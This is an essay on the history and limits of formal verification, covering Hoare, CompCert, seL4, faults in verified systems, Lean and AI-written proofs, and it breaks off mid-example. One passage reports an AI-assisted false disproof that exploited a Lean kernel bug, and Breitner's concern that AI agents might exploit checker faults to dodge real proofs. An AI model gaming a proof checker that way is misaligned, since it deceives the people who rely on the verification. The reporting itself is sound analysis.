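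A message to a system safety mailing list, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, gives the size of the Métro project. Slides titled *Using B as a High Level Programming Language* (2021) give figures for a later project, the shuttle at Roissy airport near Paris.

| | Line 14, completed 1998 | Roissy shuttle, completed 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,600 |
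| Share that needed interactive proof | 8.1% | About 3% |

On line 14, people had to guide about 2,250 proofs, which took 7.1 person-months. At roughly 320 proofs per person-month, most must have been as routine as the critics had expected. The 7.1 person-months don't include writing the models, and the engineers proved only the properties that mattered for safety. They had also chosen a favourable case, since the rules for keeping trains apart change less often than payroll rules.

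The proofs still relied on facts about the railway. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* (Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues) describes software that Siemens had proved correct for the San Juan metro. The proof relied on assumptions about the track layout, which engineers had to check separately for the real network. Their B prover ran out of memory on about 80 of these properties, so they turned to another tool. Brian Cantwell Smith had worried about facts that designers leave out of their models. Siemens could check only the assumptions its engineers had written down, but it checked those routinely.

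### Hoare asks why software works

Most programmers used neither B nor a model checker, and most of their software worked anyway. *Dependability Then and Now* (Stavridou, 2002) cites a talk Hoare gave on this puzzle in Edinburgh in March 1994. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), Hoare asked why "twenty years of pessimistic predictions" had turned out to be false.

Researchers had expected unreliability to limit the size of software. This seemed reasonable because professional programs contained between one and ten errors per thousand lines, any of which might in principle bring down a whole system. Yet by 1996 telephone exchanges were running tens of millions of lines, with thousands of updates a year. Hoare conceded that program correctness had proved "far less serious than predicted", and remarked that false predictions were now "needed just to maintain a declining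 flow of funds for research". He also conceded that formal proof had played only a small direct part in making software more reliable than expected.

He credited five things:

- **Management.** Experienced colleagues review a project at every stage, from requirements to code, and can send it back.
- **Testing.** Dijkstra was right that tests cannot show the absence of bugs, but Hoare argued that they assess the people and methods that produced the program. If a severe set of tests finds nothing, the team probably works well.
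- **Debugging.** Programmers quickly remove the errors that users are likely to meet.
- **Over-engineering.** Programs check one another's data and restart after a fault. Such checks had lengthened the average time between crashes of one kind of system from hours to months.
- **Programming methods.** Ideas from research on proofs had led to better languages and clearer programs, even where nobody proved anything.

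Hoare compared bugs to two kinds of mosquito, one that bites at once and one that hardly ever bites. Suppose users of a mature system report 100 new errors a year, and each error is so obscure that it should recur only once in 5,000 years. The system must contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 such errors. At 100 corrections a year, removing a fifth of them would take 1,000 years. Hoare thought everyone was better off leaving such errors alone at this stage.

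This explains how a program can be full of errors and still be useful, but he called the idea of two populations of bugs a conjecture and suggested that researchers test it. The explanation also depends on people continuing to use the system in the same way, which an enemy or a spy would not do. Intel estimated that the Pentium fault would very rarely affect users, but it still cost $475 million.

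Hoare still recommended proof for the parts of large systems where errors depend on timing, such as the rules that stop two processes from using the same resource at once. Such errors can escape tests for years and then cause a very expensive failure. Twenty-two years later, *Software quality* (2018), a blog post about his paper, raised his question again because systems had grown far larger and formal methods were still uncommon.

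### Deaths related to computers

Hoare supported his concession with research by Donald MacKenzie that, as Hoare remembered it, attributed "only ten or so" of several thousand deaths to software errors. In *Knowing Machines*, however, MacKenzie counted about 1,100 accidental deaths worldwide up to the end of 1992, including 30 from software errors.

MacKenzie went through every issue of *Software Engineering Notes*, where the computer scientist Peter Neumann collected reports of computer failures, and looked for an official inquiry or independent investigation of each fatal accident. He counted a death if a computer was an important cause, even if it worked properly and people misunderstood it. He left out civilians killed by weapons that worked as intended. He estimated the total at 1,100 ± 1,000 deaths, with a wide margin because a stricter definition would greatly reduce the total and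 unreported accidents might double it.

| Main cause | Deaths | Share of the 1,075 counted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Physical failure or interference, such as stray radio signals | 48 | 4% |
| Software error | 30 | 3% |
| Interaction between people and computers | 988, plus "tens" of cancer patients | 92% |
| Too little information to tell | 9 | 1% |

Of the 30 deaths from software errors, two followed overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine. The other 28 were American soldiers killed at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, when a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud. The Patriot counted time in tenths of a second, but a tenth has no exact binary form, so converting the count to seconds introduced an error of about 0.0001 per cent. Programmers had improved the conversion but missed one place, so two parts of the program used different times. After 100 hours without a restart,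 the difference had grown to about a third of a second, and the system lost track of the incoming missile.

An attempt to prove that the two times always agreed closely enough would have failed and exposed the missing correction. But army officials had assumed that nobody would run a battery for so long. If the verifiers had made that assumption a precondition, the proof might have succeeded despite the fault. The programmers had already found the error, but the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

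Program proofs could therefore have prevented at most about 3 per cent of the deaths, unless software errors lay hidden among the other cases. Most of the rest involved software that apparently did what its designers intended. At a hospital in North Staffordshire, staff entered a correction to the radiation dose that the program was already making. If the correction were 10 per cent, applying it twice would cut the dose to 81 per cent of the uncorrected figure. The mistake reduced the chances of survival of "tens" of patients, according to MacKenzie. In 1992 an Airbus crashed near Strasbourg and killed 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots had meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had selected 3,300 feet per minute. The display showed both settings as two digits.

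The 3 per cent figure depends heavily on three airliner incidents, which caused 816 of the deaths. Without them, the share due to software would be nearly 12 per cent, or somewhat less with the cancer patients included. MacKenzie also suspected that reports missed some software errors, because they leave no wreckage. In a review, *Hi-tech, low tech, best tech*, the engineer Eric Laithwaite complained that it was obvious that computers had killed fewer people than road traffic. His complaint was fair about the total, but how the deaths divided by cause was far less obvious.

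MacKenzie also attributed the low total to designers' caution, so it does not prove that the software was good. Designers believed that computers were dangerous, so they kept the machines out of many critical tasks and surrounded them with mechanical locks and backup systems. If proofs persuaded designers to drop these precautions, the result could be what De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had called the Titanic effect, a term MacKenzie also used.

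### Had the advocates retreated?

Advocates of verification arguably lowered their claims during these years, and Hoare's writing supports this view. He had once said that a proof made tests unnecessary, but in 1996 he told programmers "don't stop the tests: they are still essential". He had also expected the practical advantages of proof to outweigh its difficulties, but now recommended formal calculation mainly for the most critical parts of a system. McCarthy's hope of almost eliminating debugging had also gone unfulfilled in ordinary programming.

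The rival reading is that critics attacked claims few people ever made. This is right about the claim Fetzer cared about most, that a proof can make a physical machine's behaviour certain. Hoare in 1969 and Donald Good in 1985 had already disclaimed it. Harrison repeated this old qualification in 2008 when he said that the proof does not cover the actual system or its actual requirements.

Advocates retreated on how widely programmers would need proofs and how much testing proofs would replace. They had much less to retract about certainty. The critics' role in this retreat is hard to establish. Hoare's explanation of why software was reliable included safety margins and the correction of faults found in use. This resembles the engineering that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had recommended, but he did not credit them. As evidence for his change of mind, he cited telephone exchanges, aircraft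 and operating systems that worked.

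## Large verified systems and the faults found in them, 2006 to 2026

In 1979 neither side had objective evidence of how verification compared with testing. From about 2006 researchers verified a compiler, an operating-system kernel and a library of cryptographic code. Other researchers then searched for faults in programs with machine-checked proofs and recorded what they found.

### CompCert

CompCert is a compiler that translates most of the C programming language into assembly language. Xavier Leroy led the project at INRIA, the French computer science institute. Engineers usually verify a program's source code, so a mistake in the compiler can still introduce errors into a verified program. Leroy presented a machine-checked proof about the compiler itself in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009).

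CompCert's theorem applies if the compiler translates the source program without reporting an error and the source program never does anything undefined, such as reading outside an array. The compiled program then does only what the source program could have done. The theorem compares the two programs' inputs and outputs, and whether they halt.

If a C version of Hoare's division program receives a divisor of 0, it must therefore still loop forever after compilation. The theorem does not cover a C version of the faulty binary search when the list is too long, because the program then reads outside the array and the compiled code may do anything. Leroy also pointed out that a compiler could satisfy the theorem by rejecting every program.

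Leroy did not have to prove every part of the compiler correct. For example, CompCert must decide which values to keep in the processor's few registers. Finding a good assignment is hard but checking one is easy, so CompCert uses unproved code to choose the assignment and a small proved checker to confirm that values needed at the same time do not share a register. If the check fails, compilation stops.

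### seL4

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine and keeps other programs apart. In 2009, a team in Sydney finished proving that the C code of their kernel, seL4, always behaves as its specification allows. The team later proved that the kernel enforces certain security properties and, for some processors, that the compiled machine code matches the C.

The table gives figures for the first published proofs and the assumptions stated in Leroy's paper and in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The figure for seL4's effort comes from the essay *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3*.

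| | CompCert | seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Proved code | About 5,900 lines, written in the language of the Coq proof assistant | About 7,500 lines of C |
| Proof | About 32,000 lines, plus 4,200 that define the languages | About 200,000 lines |
| Effort | About 3 person-years | About 20 person-years |
| Trusted without proof | The definitions of C and PowerPC assembly language, the parser, the assembler, the linker, Coq, and the tools that turn Coq text into a running program | About 340 lines of assembly language, 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware, the management of its caches, and any device that writes directly to memory |

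By 2018, CompCert had grown to about 100,000 lines of Coq and had taken six person-years of work, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

The seL4 and CompCert proofs do not combine directly. seL4's lead designer, Gernot Heiser, decided against compiling the kernel with CompCert because the two projects use different logics and might interpret C differently (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*). The seL4 team instead uses an ordinary compiler and checks its output with automatic tools. Cohn and Pygott had a similar problem with VIPER because they worked from different versions of the block model.

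### Verified cryptography

Cryptographic code suits verification because it is short and a published standard specifies the correct output for every input. Researchers at INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere wrote the HACL* library in F*, a language for writing programs and proofs about them, and used a tool to translate it into C. Mozilla began shipping some HACL* code in Firefox in 2017, and since 2023 the Python programming language has used the library for several standard functions that compute digital fingerprints of data.

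The proofs show that the code computes what the standard requires and never accesses memory it should not. They also show that secret values never affect which instructions run or which memory addresses the program uses. This last property matters because an attacker can learn a secret key by timing a device as it encrypts, as Paul Kocher had discovered. A specification that covered only the output would not have addressed this attack.

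*Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* calls verification a "ratchet", because once people discover such an omission they can add the missing property and keep the old ones. This describes what happened in cryptography well, but the ratchet offers no protection until somebody discovers the omission. The new property also holds only for the code as the verifiers modelled it. A C compiler can still introduce a jump that depends on a secret value when optimizing the program for speed.

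### Random programs against eleven compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 cases where a compiler may choose between several behaviours. Csmith avoids writing programs that depend on any of these, so each program has only one correct output. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If two compilers agreed and a third did not, the third was probably wrong.

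This method would fail if several compilers made the same mistake, but the team never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. The Eastport panel on missile defence had wanted research on whether separate teams of programmers make the same errors. The compiler result is encouraging, but the compiler writers all worked from the same written standard, and nobody had such a standard for enemy decoys.

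Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The team reported more than 325 faults, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used free compilers. CompCert had faults too, but none in the parts that Leroy had proved correct. After its developers corrected the faults Csmith found, the team spent about six years of processor time testing a newer version and found no mistranslations, which was true of no other compiler they tested.

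CompCert is simpler than GCC or LLVM, which might explain part of the difference. Leroy described its methods as textbook technology from the early 1990s, and on his small set of tests its code ran 12 per cent slower than GCC's at a common setting. But simplicity doesn't explain all of it, because 23 of the faults in GCC and LLVM appeared with optimisation switched off. The other compilers have since improved. In a later run of a million random programs, CompCert made no detectable mistake and unoptimised GCC made one. In another million, neither CompCert nor the unoptimised versions of GCC and LLVM's C compiler made any.

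Monniaux and Boulmé examined the faults found in CompCert and its variants over the following decade. The table combines examples from both papers.

| Fault in CompCert | Where it lay | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| It treated −1 as a huge positive number in a comparison; five other faults were similar | Unproved front end | Silent wrong answers |
| It put −44,432 into a 16-bit field, which can hold nothing below −32,768 | Formal definition of PowerPC assembly language, which gave no limit | The assembler rejected the code |
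| It measured the wrong one of two variables with the same name | Unproved front end | An array of 3 items instead of 4 |
| It printed the numbers for a multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order | Unproved printing code | Silent wrong answers |
| It copied blocks of memory incorrectly on four kinds of processor | Unproved code that expands one operation into several instructions | Silent wrong answers |
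| It listed some registers as unchanged by operations that change them | Formal definition of assembly language | None so far |

The fault in the last row is the most worrying for anyone who trusts proofs. The mistake did no harm because CompCert never kept anything important in those registers. But if someone had added a common optimisation that relied on the false list, CompCert would have produced wrong code and Coq would still have accepted the proof.

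Coq itself has about one critical fault a year. Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that affected CompCert, and they think it very unlikely that someone would run into one by accident and believe a false theorem. This supports McCarthy's view that a widely examined checker is reasonable to trust. Monniaux and Boulmé add that specialists pay a lot of attention to the logical foundations, while most of the actual faults in CompCert were in dull code that prints instructions, where systematic testing could have caught them.

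### Sixteen faults in three distributed systems

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides the trusted base into formal models of components, components without a model, and the tools that check proofs. The faults in CompCert were in its models and in components that had none. Another study also found faults in the tools.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several computers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. Such protocols are hard to program correctly because messages may arrive late, twice or never. The researchers read the code and documentation, and used a tool that duplicated or reordered messages and made disk operations fail. They spent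 more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols and found none, but they did find 16 other faults.

| System | Fault | Where it lay |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi | Crashed if a request arrived in pieces | Unproved code |
| Verdi | Let a client hide extra commands inside one request | Unproved code |
| Verdi | Could not restart if the last entry in its log was incomplete | Unproved code |
| Verdi | Erased its saved data before writing the replacement | Unproved code |
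| Verdi | Mistook a temporary error for the absence of saved data | Unproved code |
| Verdi | Had too little space for large incoming messages | Unproved code |
| Verdi | Stopped answering clients after trying to send too large a message | Unproved code |
| Verdi | Ran out of working memory | Assumption that there would be enough |
| Chapar | Applied an old update again if the message arrived twice | Unproved code |
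| Chapar | Never resent a lost message | Unproved code |
| Chapar | Mixed leftovers from an oversized message into later ones | Unproved code and a library it used |
| Chapar | Checked the wrong value in a test of a client program | Specification |
| IronFleet | Did not require the server to ignore repeated requests | Specification |
| IronFleet | Reported success when the theorem prover had crashed | Verification tools |
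| IronFleet | Reported success when a user interrupted the verifier | Verification tools |
| IronFleet | Came with incompatible files that made the prover crash | Verification tools |

The memory fault in Verdi was the closest to the proof, because it was in a function that a tool had generated from verified code. The function lists the entries a computer missed while it was down, and calls itself once for each entry. If the computer had missed more than 500,000 requests, these calls used up the available memory and the server crashed. The proof was about a mathematical function that can call itself any number of times, just as the proof of binary search was about whole numbers of any size.

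IronFleet's developers disputed one of the specification faults. If a network delivers the same request twice, and the request is to add 1 to a counter, most users would want the counter to go up by only 1. IronFleet's server did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the server no longer ignored duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had a different understanding of the property they had proved, and added a comment to the code to explain it. A user who had read only that the system was verified could still have expected the proof to guarantee that a duplicated request would be counted once.

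The prover crash was a more basic failure. The program that ran the verifier stopped reading the output at the verifier's usual closing message, before the line that reported the crash. Any code would have passed after such a crash, even code that asserted something false. Verifiers need their own tests because a false report of success looks exactly like a true one.

Fonseca and colleagues found no faults in the protocols. They suggest this is because one mistake in the program is enough to make unproved code fail, while a verified part fails only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides the first.

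### When the processor is not what the model describes

The proofs about seL4 and CompCert depend on models of processors. In January 2018 researchers announced an attack called Spectre, which exploits something that most such models left out. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, a paper about the fine print of security proofs, explain the problem with a fragment of C like this:

```
if (i < ARRAY_LEN) {
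    r = a[i];
}
```

The test stops the program from reading outside the array. Suppose the array has 16 items and an attacker supplies 1,000 for i. To save time, a modern processor may predict that the test will succeed and fetch item 1,000 before the comparison finishes. When the comparison fails, the processor discards the value, so r does not change. But the fetch has already changed the cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data. If later instructions use the fetched value to choose another address, the attacker can work out the value by measuring which addresses have become quicker to read.

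A proof that this program never stores an item from outside the array in r is still valid. The processor works as its designers intended, so nothing has broken in the way Fetzer's argument might suggest. The model left out the early fetch, as the radar designers at Thule had left out the moon. Murray and van Oorschot note that even a model that included the cache would have been inadequate if it left out these predictions, and that next year's discovery might require another addition.

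Row hammer is a second example. In some memory chips, an attacker who repeatedly accesses one row can flip bits in a neighbouring row. In models of memory, a cell normally changes only when a program writes to it. A proof about the program cannot rule out row hammer unless the model includes this effect.

A similar gap appeared in seL4 before either attack became a concern for its proofs. In November 2012 the seL4 team completed a 3.5-person-year proof that the kernel prevents unwanted information flows between separated programs. They warned that the proof might miss a leak through a part of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the processor they had used for the verification. The kernel did not clear a small record of certain memory operations when it switched between programs, so one program might have used the record to signal to another.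 The team then began a proof about a detailed model of the processor to look for other such leaks.

The seL4 project now states that its hardware model does not capture every way information can leak, and that its confidentiality proof does not cover timing. These gaps affect only that proof, so the kernel's C code still follows its specification even if an attacker learns a secret by timing the cache.

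Murray and van Oorschot ask how much a proof is worth when one of its many assumptions fails, and whether anyone can measure this. The seL4 case partly answers the first question, because the loss depends on which properties relied on the assumption. A device fault that overwrites the kernel's memory could invalidate all the properties at once. The case does not provide a general way to measure the loss.

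### Side effects and the remaining tests

Murray and van Oorschot also point out that people verifying a system sometimes change it to make a proof possible. seL4's information-flow proof requires users to turn off device interrupts. That is sensible if the interrupts could carry secrets, but some users only need to keep programs out of each other's memory, and they would lose a useful feature without any benefit. The seL4 team also introduced a new scheduler for the proof, and this scheduler might create timing leaks.

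In another case, researchers added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, so that they could analyse it with standard methods of proof. Their proof therefore covered a protocol that nobody had implemented. Murray and van Oorschot do not claim to know how common such problems are. They want researchers to measure how many of the changes made for a proof also stop real attacks.

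They also object to how the proofs are described to the public. In February 2018 a Google search listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own website explained why the proofs did not show this. Even experts find the theorem hard to interpret. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand it well enough to prepare two lectures.

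seL4's developers have tried to correct the impression. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that someone who downloads seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only some configurations. A careful user can find out which parts have a proof. According to *Which code is verified?*, an answer on the project's forum, every C function in a verified build has a proof or an explicit assumption, unless the kernel never calls it.

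The team still tests the kernel, as Paulson described, and reviews the assembly language, cache management and start-up code by hand. These parts are sensible to check because people found faults in similar places in CompCert and the distributed systems. The processor model needs tests too. The researchers who built the model used in the search for further leaks had compared it with several real ARM processors.

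Tests can expose a weak specification. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of a program and reruns the verifier. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing something. The tool rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification for repeated requests, after an average of 18 attempts in one function and 8,015 in another. This partly answers the objection that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised about specifications, because the tool can show that a specification does not require something the program already does, but it cannot identify requirements that nobody thought of.

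### Verified systems in 2026

*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the French company Framatome uses CompCert to build software that shuts down nuclear reactors in an emergency. Engineers draw a diagram of standard blocks, such as adders and switches, connected by lines. One program turns the diagram into C. A separate program checks that the C has the same blocks and connections, and that each block runs after the blocks that feed it. The two programs must not share any source code, because a fault common to both could go unnoticed. CompCert compiles the C only if the check succeeds. Framatome avoids all of CompCert's unproved extensions.

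Berard and Kreckel report that CompCert produced slow code for copying small blocks of data. The cause was its unproved code for copying memory, in which Monniaux and Boulmé had described silent errors on four kinds of processor. The engineers moved the work into the proved part of a variant of CompCert, although adding complicated improvements to the unproved code would have been quicker. The move let them both improve the copying and shrink the trusted base.

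Other developers accept a larger trusted base to save effort. CopilotVerifier checks C code generated by Copilot, a tool for building programs that monitor other systems as they run. Its developers wanted high assurance "at modest cost", according to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026). They trust Clang, LLVM's compiler for C, because people have tested it thoroughly and Copilot uses only a well-understood part of the language. They leave users to check that a different compiler, version or setting does not change what the program does. This is a reasonable compromise, but a user who skips this check may run a program that nobody has verified.

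### How far the pattern extends

In the studies of CompCert and the three distributed systems, nobody found a proved component that violated its specification while its assumptions held. The faults were in unproved code, specifications and models, verification tools, or assumptions about resources. This is strong evidence that proofs remove the kinds of fault they cover. The evidence is especially strong for CompCert, because Csmith's designers had aimed their tool mainly at the stages of a compiler that Leroy had proved. It is weaker for features that Csmith did not generate in 2011, including fractions, text strings and functions that call themselves.

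The evidence also comes from a few unusual programs. The proved part of seL4 has about 7,500 lines, whereas Cassandra, an unverified database that Fonseca and colleagues examined for comparison, has 374,000. Developers also designed the verified systems with proofs in mind. Leroy rewrote standard algorithms in a style that was easier to reason about and used eight intermediate languages, partly because small steps are simpler to prove. None of the three distributed systems used threads that share memory, which would have made verification much harder. These programs therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if someone tried to verify an ordinary large program that other people had already written.

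The proofs also did not cover the parts where ordinary systems fail most often. Fonseca and colleagues collected 555 faults reported over one year in Cassandra and three other unverified systems. Only 12 were in the protocols, where the verified systems had no known faults, while 390, or 70 per cent, were in data storage and management tools. Even a perfect proof of the protocols would therefore have prevented only about 2 per cent of the reported faults. The researchers warned against directly comparing the totals for the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones had far more features and users.

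## Machine-checked mathematics and proofs written by AI, 2005 to 2026

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis took mathematics as their model of how people come to trust a proof, and thought that no formal proof could replace the work of mathematical readers. Since 2005, mathematicians have used proof checkers on some of their longest proofs, and in 2026 AI systems wrote formal proofs of more than ten million lines. We can therefore now use mathematics to test the social process argument.

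### When the referees could not finish

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had wrongly claimed to prove in 1879. They reduced it to a finite set of configurations and had a computer check them all, which nobody could have done by hand. Readers had to trust a program written for this one theorem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof that the Coq proof assistant checked step by step. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), Gonthier's proof answered the worry about the program by replacing special-purpose code with a general logical checker.

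The proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, was harder for people to check. Thomas Hales announced it in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees were reportedly "99% certain" it was correct but could not check all the computations. Hales started a project to formalise the whole proof in 2003, and his team finished in 2014. A machine had then checked an important proof that a motivated community had tried and failed to check by reading.

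Lipton wrote in 2019 that a proof has to extend our understanding. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts reliability first, because science and civilisation depend on it. Mathematicians evidently want both understanding and reliability, but the same proof does not always provide both.

### The reassessment of 2009

Asperti and colleagues wrote while Hales's project was under way. They accepted that proofs and programs develop through a social process, but denied that formal verification conflicted with it. They expected mathematics to become more like programming, with people using proof checkers as they worked and not only at the end.

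Asperti and colleagues also argued that verification must be possible because programs mostly don't crash, reversing the usual argument that verification is important because programs do crash. They reasoned that a program is a long text in a strict formal language, so programmers must already have ways of managing such texts, which mathematicians could borrow. The inference is a little loose, since a program can work despite thousands of errors and a formal proof cannot contain any. But a checker points to the faulty step, which makes errors in a proof easier to find.

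The QED manifesto of the 1990s called for a group of scientists to spend perhaps a few years deciding what to formalise and in what order. It led to two workshops and then stalled. Asperti and colleagues preferred a shared library modelled on Wikipedia, to which many people could contribute at different levels of formality. The obstacle was the amount of labour required. They cited estimates of a week's work for one page of a textbook and 140 person-years for an undergraduate mathematics course.

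### Libraries as communities

Mathlib grew into the largest library among mathematicians. It is written for Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, the mathematician Mitchell Taylor (2026) gives Mathlib as his main reason for using Lean. In 1977, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis hoped that libraries of general components would do for programs what Mathlib now does for mathematics. Mathlib's contributors argue over definitions, and everyone who uses a definition has a reason to notice if it is wrong.

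One example is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the points where the function equals 0. The hypothesis is that all of them, apart from some well-understood zeros at negative even numbers, lie on the line of complex numbers with real part ½. The function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library's definition gave it an arbitrary one there. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early formal version of the hypothesis depended on this value, as Fukui recounts. If it had been 0, the number 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the formal hypothesis would have been false only because of that arbitrary choice. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point 1.

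Running a proof checker would not have revealed this question, which came up only because several people cared about the definition years before anyone had a proof that used it.

### What a kernel leaves to trust

A proof assistant is a large program that helps its user find missing steps in a proof. Most of its parts do not have to be correct, because a small component called the kernel checks the finished proof. In an example from de Moura's slides *Lean*, the user proves that 3 is odd by supplying a whole number k for which 3 = 2k + 1. The kernel accepts 1 and rejects 2, whether the number came from a person, a search program or a language model.

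Kernels have faults too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a formal disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI, that Lean accepted even though it was invalid. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd.

According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), a missing check caused the bug. When the kernel processed certain definitions of new data types, it dropped one argument before examining it. Someone could put nonsense in that argument and derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

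Kumar had checked that argument with a separate checker called nanoda, but his version was a week out of date and contained an unrelated fault. The disproof happened to use an expression that this version wrongly accepted. Kumar believed this was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the fault.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that also breaks down. De Moura drew the opposite lesson, noting that it had taken two distinct faults to fool both programs. An up-to-date nanoda would presumably have rejected the disproof, so the episode supports updating the second checker more than abandoning it.

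McCarthy, and later Monniaux and Boulmé, judged that faults in a checker were unlikely to do harm, but they were thinking of accidents. Their judgment is less reassuring when an AI system can search for faults on purpose. In *Riemann con leche*, Lean developer Joachim Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding faults in 2026, and that people worried an AI agent might exploit one to avoid the effort of a real proof. He had not yet seen an agent do so without being asked.

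Software outside the kernel can also mislead a user. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, described a fault in a Lean function that cuts pieces out of text. The security company Trail of Bits used this fault to make Lean's editor show its marks of success beside a nonsensical proof. The kernel's logic was sound, but the user saw a false report of success, as with IronFleet's verifier, which had reported success after a crash.

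### A checker with its own proof

Lean's developers responded partly by verifying a checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Anthropic's model Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's heavy supervision. Claude proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Con-leche is a useful example of verified code written by AI because its specification is short and many people want it to be right.

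The theorem alone would not make con-leche useful, because a checker that rejected every proof would satisfy it, just as a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy CompCert's theorem. Users also need evidence that con-leche accepts valid proofs. That evidence comes from ordinary testing, in which con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

McCarthy's regress also remains, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A fault in Lean's compiler could also make a correct checker give wrong results. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler fault would now have to affect both languages in the same way. The trusted base is still not empty, but an attacker would have much less to exploit.

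### Proving something other than the theorem

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, in more than 13 million lines. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. This proof is even less readable than the 20,000-line verification that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had imagined. But a reader who trusts the checker has to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on.

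A formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by Buzzard on the Xena blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's theorem: for all whole numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a whole number here, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it.

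Someone who tried to prove this version would soon find the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because the proof checker will accept its proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of which included some Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13 per cent, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from later in the paper. Unlike the sellers of VIPER, OpenAI had not claimed that the formal proofs covered everything, but someone who heard only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could still have assumed that they did.

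The 13 per cent figure counts missing main theorems. It does not measure how often a formal statement looks right but has a subtle error that takes an expert to detect. Buzzard noted that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures.

Sometimes the definitions alone are too long to read quickly. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

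That evidence rules out only one kind of mistake in the definitions. If a mistaken definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But the proof would still pass if a mistake had included too many groups, because the theorem would then be weaker but still true.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Experts may still want to read a proof that a machine has certified. In 1998 researchers showed that the probability of a quantum computer answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of its input. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies noticeably, some bit has a noticeable influence on it, and they worked out what this would mean for how much a quantum computer can gain on random inputs.

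PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example with four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

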